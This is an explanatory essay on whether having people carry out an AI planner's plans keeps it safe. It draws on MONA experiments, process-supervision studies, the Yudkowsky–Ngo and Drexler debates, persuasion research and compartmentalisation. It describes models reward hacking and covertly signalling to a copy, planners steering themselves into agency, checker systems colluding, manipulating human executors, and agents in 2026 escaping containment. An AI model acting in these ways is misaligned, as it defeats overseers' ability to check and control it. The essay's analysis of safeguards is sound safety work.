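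*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures for the camera task from the original project's released data. With ordinary training, the system cheated 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, it never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

The results are striking, but the researchers had built the opportunities to cheat into the tasks. They also told the programming model that it was a "bad programmer" so that it would start with room to improve. In the camera task, they calculated the approval from the behaviour they wanted, so the overseer already knew the right answer.

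### What MONA costs and where it fails

In the programming task, the model trained with MONA scored lower on the reward used in training, although its programs did better on separate tests. In the loan task, it lost the accuracy that came from using nationality. The designers didn't want the extra reward or the extra accuracy, so the experiments provide little evidence of how much is lost when a model misses a good strategy that people don't understand.

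Farquhar and colleagues expect such a drawback. Their example is Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a blunder. A human overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. They advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025 because they thought better monitoring would be enough. AI systems have become much more capable since then, so that advice may no longer hold.

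MONA also can't prevent cheating that fits into one step. In the programming task, a model could write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. For a planner, a 100-page launch plan is one step if the manager approves it all at once, and it could contain an entire scheme. She would have to approve it in parts small enough to understand.

The approval also must not depend on the outcomes of the system's own actions. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make the final decision, and rewarded the rewrite according to how well that decision turned out. The model being trained learned to signal nationality to the copy through the tone of the rewrite, and the cheating returned. The blender company could make the same mistake by running each plan through a sales simulation and using the result as its approval.

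Heath replaced the ideal approval in the camera task with approval from small trained models. The best reported run had no cheating, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, and a system that mostly fails has few opportunities to cheat. These runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most settings only once. Longer training might have improved performance or brought the cheating back.

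### Earlier studies with mathematics problems

Before MONA, researchers had mostly compared the two kinds of feedback on mathematics problems, where they could check both the answer and the working. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained language models on grade-school problems. Some of the training used a *reward model*, a model trained to predict whether an answer or a step is right. Each system below made 96 attempts at a problem and used a reward model to choose one:

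| What the training rewarded | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Scores from a reward model trained on final answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Scores from a reward model trained on people's judgments of steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Judging steps seems to have greatly reduced faulty reasoning, but the system in the last row also started by imitating solutions written by people. A system that started the same way but used a reward model trained on final answers did about as well, with 12.7% wrong answers and 3.4% faulty reasoning. Uesato and colleagues were surprised to find that reward models trained on final answers agreed more closely with people's judgments of the steps than with the final-answer labels used to train them.

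About six months later, OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reported a clearer advantage on harder problems. Reward models chose among many attempted solutions to each problem. The model trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78% of a sample of problems, compared with 72% for the model trained on final answers. OpenAI called this a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also worked better, but said nobody knew whether this would hold outside mathematics.

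Neither study tested what MONA tests, because a system rewarded for every step can still learn to use early steps to earn more later. The systems with ordinary training did this in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. Steps in mathematics are also unusually easy to judge. A manager can't look at a price of €59 and see that it is wrong, as a teacher can with a line of algebra.

### How developers train leading systems now

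Developers have since relied heavily on rewarding results that a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a well-known reasoning model. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that an early version learned from simple rules that rewarded correct answers and the right format. DeepSeek also tried rewarding individual steps, but gave up because steps in general reasoning were hard to define and hard to check. It also found that models learned to exploit the step scores. DeepSeek later trained the model to be helpful and harmless as well.

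Researchers still use feedback on individual steps, but they often derive it from results. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes methods that score a step by having a model continue from it many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that developers of AI agents have to estimate whether an action was right from what eventually happens. This kind of feedback brings back the dependence on results that MONA is meant to avoid.

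OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much less about how they train their newest models, so outsiders don't know exactly how they combine these methods. A company that buys a planner should assume that the developer has already rewarded it for results in mathematics and programming, and perhaps in longer tasks. The company can keep its own sales figures out of any further training, but it can't undo the developer's training.

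### Can a planner surpass its judges?

A planner that learns only from what its judges approve may still become better at planning than they are, because judging a plan is usually easier than writing one. For example, a manager may see at once that a particular hinge solves a problem, even if they could never have thought of it themselves.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a simple version of this. Suppose the approval correctly estimates how well the judge herself would do if she took over after the planner's next action. If the training works perfectly, then in every situation $s$

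$$V_{\text{planner}}(s) \geq V_{\text{judge}}(s)$$

where $V$ is the total reward that each can expect. The planner could always do what the judge would have done, so it does something else only when that scores at least as well. It can therefore beat a system that merely imitates her.

Real judges make mistakes, and a planner that considers many options will find some plans that they overrate. Suppose the quality of draft plans and the judge's errors both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of one point. If she picks the draft that looks best to her out of five, it will be about 0.8 points better than average. With 100 drafts, the one she picks will be about 1.8 points better than average, but she will rate it 3.5 points better. So more searching improves the chosen plan but also makes her overrate it more. If some drafts contain an error that she consistently misses, more searching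 could make the chosen plan worse.

The company can also improve the judging. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an overseer could use prediction markets or commission research projects, since she can take as long as she likes during training. But traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden hints about nationality in a loan application and correctly predict a high reward, which would lead the overseer to approve the cheating unknowingly.

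Another reply is that a planner can learn from the results of past projects without being rewarded for its own. Suppose the company has records of 2,000 earlier product launches, with the original plans and the sales that followed. It could train a separate model to predict sales from a plan, then stop training that model and let the judge consult it. The planner could then benefit from patterns that no judge had noticed, such as a tendency for launches in March to do badly. Stuhlmüller and Byun describe a cautious way to use such predictions, in which people first pick several options that look about equally good and then use the predictions to choose among them.

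Records of past launches have gaps. Companies may not have kept the plans for products they cancelled, and nobody wrote down the repairs staff made along the way. The predictor will be least reliable for plans unlike any in the records, which are the ones most likely to surpass what people have done. If the company keeps adding the results of its planner's own plans to the records and retraining the predictor, it will gradually go back to rewarding the planner for results.

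Small experiments could help people judge unfamiliar ideas. A manager who can't see why an odd-looking jug should pour better may still approve €50 for a printed copy. If it pours well, she can approve the next step for a reason she understands. This wouldn't have helped with Move 37, because a player can't test a move in a Go match and then take it back, but product designers can test many ideas cheaply.

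Choosing drug targets would be much harder to learn this way. Experts have already approved every drug that enters a Phase II trial, and only about 28% pass. A planner that learned only to win those experts' approval would probably choose targets about as badly as they do. Records of earlier trials should help more, although companies have tested few drugs against some of the most original targets. People may have to run new trials on those targets to find out whether the planner was right.

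## Whether human execution limits what a planner can bring about

A company can't be sure what goals its planner has learned, but it can require that people carry out the plans. Suppose the blender planner recommends a new plastic for the jug. The plastic is cheap and passes the drop test, and the planner's explanation is 90 pages of chemistry that nobody at the company can follow. The managers or the toolmaker can reject the plastic, but this protects the company only if one of them would recognise a bad one.

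### People as part of the machinery

In a written debate with Yudkowsky in September 2021, Ngo described a system that plans far better than people do but only writes its plans down for them to read. Yudkowsky asked why this would be safer than letting the system act directly. If a superintelligent system designs microscopic machines, he said, it makes no obvious difference whether it sends DNA sequences straight to a laboratory or people read them and retype them into an email. In that case, the people pass the sequences along much as the email server does.

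Yudkowsky thought a system could be dangerous without having anything like a wish or a grudge. He imagined a malfunctioning time machine that outputs the actions that will lead to the most paperclips. Although it has no mind, it would output actions that kill its operators if their deaths led to more paperclips.

This argument assumes that the planner is very good at finding ways to reach its target, including ways that work through the people who read the plan. It also assumes that those people pass on what the planner wrote without changing anything important. The second assumption holds for someone retyping a DNA sequence, but not for a toolmaker who thickens a wall because it looks wrong.

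Yudkowsky has since argued that reading the plan carefully wouldn't help much either. People would use such a planner for a very hard goal because it would draw on knowledge about the world that they don't have. If they could foresee everything its plan would do, they could probably have managed without it. He compares them to someone in the thirteenth century who could study the whole design of an air conditioner and still not understand why the air comes out cold.

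This assumes that the readers lack some essential knowledge and can't get it in time, but they can often get it by testing. A medieval smith with the right parts could build one small air conditioner and feel the cold air, and the blender company can have a few jugs made and test them. Such trials don't help when the harm appears only at full scale or after many years, or when the first failure is too serious to recover from. Yudkowsky is mostly concerned with that last case.

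### Plans for very hard goals

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), argued in 2023 that the danger lies in the plans, whoever writes them. He imagined picking a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down that would achieve some technological goal far beyond present human ability, such as a fast computer emulation of a human brain. He expected that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone.

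Bensinger gave two main reasons. A goal that hard usually requires knowledge and technology that could also do a lot of damage, and a plan is more likely to succeed if it involves gathering as many resources as possible and removing anyone who might interfere.

Bensinger's argument doesn't apply to every goal. A plan picked at random from those that would bring a blender to market might well include some fraud, but it probably wouldn't threaten humanity. The argument also assumes that AI systems will produce plans that resemble random successful plans more than the plans of careful people. Bensinger thought AI development was heading that way. He added that learning from human writing wouldn't prevent this, because a system can predict people well without being like them, just as a weather model doesn't have to be like a cloud. This assumption about AI plans is the weakest part of the argument,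 since nobody can sample the plans he describes or measure how closely a real system's plans resemble them.

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a partly fictional dialogue between its writer and the researcher John Wentworth, applies similar reasoning to a system that only answers questions. Someone might ask such a system for 100 ways to cure cancer and expect about half to be reasonable. Wentworth's character replies that most possible plans don't work, and that most that do work involve gaining power in ways that are bad for people. A reader would have to go through a great many plans to find a good one, and recognise it.

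Some arithmetic shows how much depends on what the system tends to produce. Suppose a reviewer approves every good plan and catches 99% of the harmful ones. If half the plans she sees are good, then 99% of the plans she approves are good. If only one plan in 1,000 is good, she approves about ten harmful plans for every good one:

$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.09$$

So the same reviewer could be a strong safeguard or nearly useless. If the company trains the planner to produce only plans that look reasonable to her, more of its plans may be good, but the harmful ones that remain will be harder to catch.

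### Recommending more freedom for the planner

Stuart Armstrong argued in *Tools want to become agents* that a very capable planner might recommend that people let it act. A good plan makes the best use of the AI owner's resources, including money, energy, influence and the AI system itself. If the system is more capable than the owner's staff, the best plan for almost any goal may be to turn the system into an agent with that goal.

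A plan could turn the planning system into an agent without saying so openly. This might be a side effect of a complicated plan, or the plan might have people consult the system so often, and follow it so reliably, that it becomes an agent in effect. For example, a plan might include linking the blender company's forecasts to its ordering system as one sensible-looking item in a list of savings.

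Armstrong's argument requires only that the planner considers changes to its own role, that acting directly would work better than going through people, and that nobody has ruled such changes out. Despite the title, the tool doesn't need to want anything. A commenter objected that a tool with a limited instruction, such as to do one thing and then stop, would have no reason to create an agent. Someone replied that the tool can stop after suggesting a plan, and that plan can still be to turn the tool into an agent.

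A company could forbid any plan that gives the planner new powers. This should work well against an open proposal to expand those powers, but less well against a series of small changes made for convenience. One commenter asked how anyone would keep people from making a tool more like an agent when each small step seems like a good idea. This gradual expansion is the more realistic danger for most companies, especially when their competitors are taking the same steps.

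Nate Soares, then the executive director of Yudkowsky's institute, objected to Drexler's idea of dividing the work among AI services. He expected that either the services would be too narrow to include what makes intelligence powerful, and so wouldn't achieve anything very hard, or one of them would be so capable that making it safe would be as difficult as making a single powerful system safe.

Soares assumes that hard goals need a lot of general intelligence in a single component, and that such a component is dangerous even if its job is limited. If ten AI systems work on the blender and one of them invents the new plastic, the other nine don't help the company understand it.

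### Search that leaves people out

In the comments on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Ngo answered the cancer example by substituting other goals, such as beating a chess grandmaster, proving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous unsolved problem in mathematics), founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same form for each goal, but it is clearly wrong about chess, because chess programs search huge numbers of moves and evaluate the consequences without trying to acquire money or power. Ngo was willing to suppose that the argument was right about the galaxy, but asked why curing cancer should be more like conquering the galaxy than like playing chess.

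He replied that a strong search does not have to come from a dangerous agent. One commenter responded that chess programs are safe because programmers can describe every move the programs can make, which nobody can do for medicine or business. Another imagined an adviser that looks for the surest way to beat a grandmaster and suggests that the player ask him about his trip to Madrid. The grandmaster realises from the question that the player knows about his affair and loses on purpose.

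Ngo accepted that a more agent-like system might do better at a task, but he thought less agent-like systems might still do it very well, so developers who train for success wouldn't necessarily get the dangerous, agent-like kind. Evolution shaped people to compete with each other but put very little pressure on them to do science. An AI system could be better at science than at competing with people, and might cure a disease long before it could take over a country.

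The chess example also suggests which planning tasks are safer. The company can give a program a list of wire thicknesses, magnets and housings, along with a simulator that contains no people, and let it search without limit for the best motor. A program that looks for ways to sell more blenders has to consider buyers, shop managers and inspectors, so it could find plans that mislead them.

Yudkowsky accepted that it would plausibly be much easier to build a safe system for proving theorems than one for most useful work. He placed a system that only analyses data it had no part in collecting somewhere between mathematics and active science. He considered designing experiments riskier because the system has to plan actions that cause particular results.

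Yudkowsky didn't think developers could easily train a system to be good at one kind of planning and bad at another. He said the methods a system learns for driving red cars would also let it drive blue ones. Ngo asked whether training could at least produce a planner that spends 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that 1% would be lethal for a system able to design microscopic machines, and that the share would have to be so small that the system never finished working out how to kill its operators.

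Yudkowsky conceded to Ngo that a planner that works only on hypothetical situations, if developers could build one, might be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". But anyone could then describe the real world to it as the hypothetical situation and add one line of code to carry out its plans.

### Limited tasks and rival critics

Drexler's reply is mainly about goals. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he accepts that a system persistently pursuing an unlimited goal would have reason to gather resources and protect itself, but denies that very capable systems need such goals. Animals that didn't protect themselves left no descendants, whereas developers select AI models for how well they do their tasks. A task with a budget and a deadline also rewards using fewer resources. A planner has finished its job even if managers reject the plan.

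This is a good answer to Armstrong. If the company asks for a launch plan that costs at most €500,000 and leaves the planner's role unchanged, the planner can meet that request without seeking more power. It is a weaker answer to Bensinger, whose example, a single working brain emulation, is also a limited goal. The question there is whether any plan for something so hard would be safe, even if the planner has no further goals. A budget also limits spending more than it limits methods, since a bribe can be cheap.

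Drexler relies on competing planners, critics and monitors to help people judge plans they can't judge alone. This contradicts Yudkowsky's assumption that readers have only their own knowledge to work with. A manager doesn't need to understand 90 pages of chemistry if a critic can point to one paragraph and propose a test that would show whether it is wrong. But this works only if the critic finds the flaw and the manager can tell a real flaw from an invented one.

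The AI systems might also cooperate against the company. Drexler thinks developers can make this difficult by giving systems opposing roles, training them differently and limiting how they communicate. Yudkowsky doubts that this would work with sufficiently advanced systems. In one of his examples, a system that designs microscopic machines hides something in the design that would benefit the system checking it. The checker notices this and approves the design, while people see nothing wrong. This works only if the checker cares about what happens later and trusts a promise it can only infer from the design, and Drexler's arrangement tries to remove both conditions.

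Drexler replies to Soares that the services needn't be narrow, because any role can go to an extremely capable system. He also argues that each component needn't be trustworthy, because the people and systems around it can catch its failures. They still disagree about whether critics and monitors could keep up with the most capable component. Drexler lists deceptive systems, reward hacking and human misuse among the remaining risks, but regards them as engineering and governance problems that aren't inevitable in capable systems.

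*Decomposing Agency* also rejects the assumption that a planner's own aims must affect its plans, since a homeowner can think like a burglar without wanting to be one. It adds that an adviser may have habits that somewhat bias its advice but are unlikely to lead it to seek power, like a friend who would never suggest breaking the law.

A planner without hidden aims could still recommend the wrong plastic, so the absence of hidden aims doesn't answer Bensinger's argument or the time machine example, but it does make the other checks much more useful. If the toolmaker asks such a planner what might go wrong with the plastic, it has no reason to leave anything out, whereas a planner with hidden aims might explain away the one result that could have exposed them.

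### What people notice and whether they refuse

To stop a harmful plan, someone carrying it out has to see the harmful part, understand that it is harmful and be willing to refuse. The toolmaker can see that a wall is too thin, but neither he nor the sales manager can see that a plastic will start to release something poisonous after two years of contact with hot soup.

Even people who notice that something is wrong may go along with it. In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told participants to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks. The shocks were fake, but the participants weren't supposed to know. In a standard version, 26 out of 40 continued to the highest level. When the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth did, and some secretly gave weaker shocks than he had ordered. Later researchers found that many participants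 had doubted the shocks were real, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how people treat real victims. The results still suggest that a distant authority is easier to disobey, which may be one advantage of getting a planner's instructions in writing.

Recent experiments with AI advice are less encouraging. Researchers call accepting wrong advice *over-reliance* and rejecting right advice *under-reliance*. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. Someone who usually agrees with an AI system may be doing this well or may not be checking its advice at all.

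*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI system's advice was right three times out of four. People followed 68% of the right advice and 56% of the wrong advice with one version of the interface, and 77% and 65% with another. The second version made people more trusting without making them noticeably better at spotting mistakes. More generally, richer interfaces didn't help people distinguish good advice from bad.

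People overrode wrong advice in 9.7% of all trials and right advice in 20.8%. If they had accepted all the advice, they would have been right 75% of the time. With their overrides, they could have been right at most 64% of the time, assuming every override of wrong advice led to the right answer.

Adding more reviewers would stop more wrong instructions, but also more right ones. At these rates, a single reviewer lets through 61% of wrong advice. If three people judged each instruction independently and any of them could stop it, only about 23% of the wrong instructions would get through, but about 62% of the right ones would be stopped too. The company might accept that for a decision it can't reverse, such as approving a new plastic, but it couldn't run a factory with most of the right instructions blocked.

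*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which an AI system gave advice that was usually wrong. Merely having access to the advice almost eliminated people's willingness to say they didn't know. Without a reward for accuracy, people with the advice answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right. Some must have abandoned answers they knew or could have worked out. When the researchers rewarded accuracy, people relied on the AI system less and overrode it more often.

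When a company depends on executors to catch bad plans, "I don't know" is often the most useful thing a reviewer can say, because it gives the company a reason to run another test. The company could reward staff for well-founded doubts, including those that turn out to be wrong, and it shouldn't pay a laboratory that reviews its plans by the number it approves. Experience should also help, but a toolmaker who has cut moulds for 20 years will probably judge a drawing of a jug much better than the chemistry of its plastic.

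### When the planner argues for its plan

The planner may also be very good at talking people out of their doubts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the studies of opinion, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a persuader. The researchers compared each change with the change after a chat on an unrelated topic.

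| Human persuaders | Change they produced (points) | Additional change from AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the positions and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing. For the coaching, they could practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. In a separate study, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional fundraisers, so its advantage extends to some real decisions.

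Much of the advantage seems to come from how much the AI systems write. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI system to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

The participants were members of the public, not professionals checking a plan, and the researchers had told the AI systems to persuade them. A planner without that instruction may not try to persuade anyone. But knowing more about the issue protected people only modestly. The AI systems' advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more and 7.0 points among those who knew less.

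The results also bear on Ngo's hope for a planner that is much better at science than at influencing people. The experiments used general-purpose models of the kind that companies also use to write plans and programs. At least for now, developers sell both abilities together, as Yudkowsky's comparison with red and blue cars would suggest. But a model that can persuade people won't necessarily choose to manipulate them, and the experiments didn't test what the models do when nobody asks them to persuade anyone.

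The blender company could limit the planner to a short written case for each important decision and give a critic the same space to reply. The manager would then decide without talking to either. This would make it harder to overwhelm her with arguments, although a short case can also omit an important detail. The toolmaker still needs to question the planner while he works. The company could allow this and refer any change to the agreed design back to the manager.

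### Small tasks and the whole plan

A company can divide a plan so that each person or AI system gets only what it needs for one task. This limits the damage any of them can do alone, but it also makes them less likely to understand the whole plan well enough to object to it.

Suppose the harm in a plan becomes visible only to someone who sees two particular tasks out of 20. For example, one document might change the plastic, and another might replace the test that would have caught the problem. If the company divides the tasks equally and at random among its staff, the chance that the same person gets both is:

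| Number of workers | Share of the tasks that each controls | Chance that one worker sees both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 47% |
| 4 | 25% | 21% |
| 10 | 10% | 5% |
| 20 | 5% | 0% |

In practice, workers talk to each other, which improves the odds unless the company forbids it. Even someone with both documents may miss the connection.

One version of Milgram's obedience experiment resembles the case where people carry out parts of an AI's plan. Participants did a supporting task while somebody else gave the shocks, and 37 out of 40 continued to the end. They could hear what was happening, so they didn't lack information. Having only a small part may have made them feel less responsible.

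The United States divided the work on its first atomic bombs into strict compartments, and most of the workers at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, didn't know what they were making. This protected the secret and let the government use the labour of tens of thousands of people who had no chance to object to the purpose. It also caused safety problems. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that staff at Oak Ridge were handling uranium solutions without knowing that water greatly reduces the amount needed for a dangerous chain reaction. Scientists from the Los Alamos laboratory had to explain this to them.

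Feynman recalled a team at Los Alamos who operated calculating machines without knowing what the numbers were for. They finished three problems in nine months. After he got permission to tell them about the project, they invented better methods and finished nine in three months. Other things may have changed too, but his story suggests that withholding a project's purpose from the people working on it can slow the work as well as reduce oversight.

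The trade-off is less severe if the company limits what people can do but not what they can read. The toolmaker's authority can stop at €80,000 while he has access to the whole launch plan, including the reasons for the new plastic. He won't read most of it, so the company should also pay someone to follow important changes across all the documents and give that person the right to stop the work.

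For the AI systems, narrower compartments make more sense. A model that designs the motor doesn't need the names of the inspectors or the manager's messages, and if it has hidden aims, people it knows nothing about will be harder for it to manipulate. But too little information would make it a worse planner, and a critic may need to see nearly everything. The company would then have to control closely what the critic can do and whom it can contact.

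### What withholding the power to act would prevent

In 2026, AI developers disclosed several cases in which their agents had done things nobody had authorised, including breaking into other organisations' computers. These agents could run programs and use networks directly. A system that could only write documents would have needed people to carry out these actions, and many of them would probably have refused.

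Some of those agents had got past barriers that were supposed to contain them, so calling a system a planner isn't enough to stop it from acting. A planner may need to run simulations, search the internet or send questions to suppliers, and each of these gives it some way to act. It could do harm this way before it finished a plan. To get the full benefit of leaving execution to people, the blender company would have to run the simulations on isolated computers and have a person send the questions.

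Here is roughly what withholding direct action would do for different kinds of harm:

| Harm | Does it help? |
|---|---|
| The planner breaks into a computer or copies itself elsewhere | A lot, if its computer is properly isolated |
| A mistake spreads within seconds, such as an order for 50,000 motors | A lot, because a person has time to notice |
| An instruction is obviously dangerous or illegal | Usually, if staff can refuse without losing their jobs |
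| The harm appears only when someone combines several tasks | Only if someone looks at them together |
| The plastic has an effect that nobody knows how to test for | Very little |
| The planner misleads the person who reads its plan | Very little, because reading is how the planner reaches her |
| The managers want a harmful plan | Very little, unless their staff refuse |

The number of people a plan needs also makes a difference. Suppose each person who handles a harmful plan has a 10% chance of recognising it and stopping it, independently of the others. The plan gets past three people 73% of the time but past 20 people only 12% of the time:

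$$0.9^{3} \approx 0.73 \qquad\qquad 0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

If 20 people carry out a plan and a persuasive planner reduces each person's chance of stopping it to 2%, the plan gets past all of them about two times in three. The same happens if staff get used to good plans and stop checking them.

Requiring people to carry out plans should work best as a safeguard against large projects whose harm is visible to many of those involved. Building an illegal factory takes hundreds of workers, suppliers and officials, and some of them will probably ask what it is for. The safeguard is much weaker when one skilled person could carry out a dangerous design alone. In that case, the company has to keep the planner from writing the design or control who can read it.
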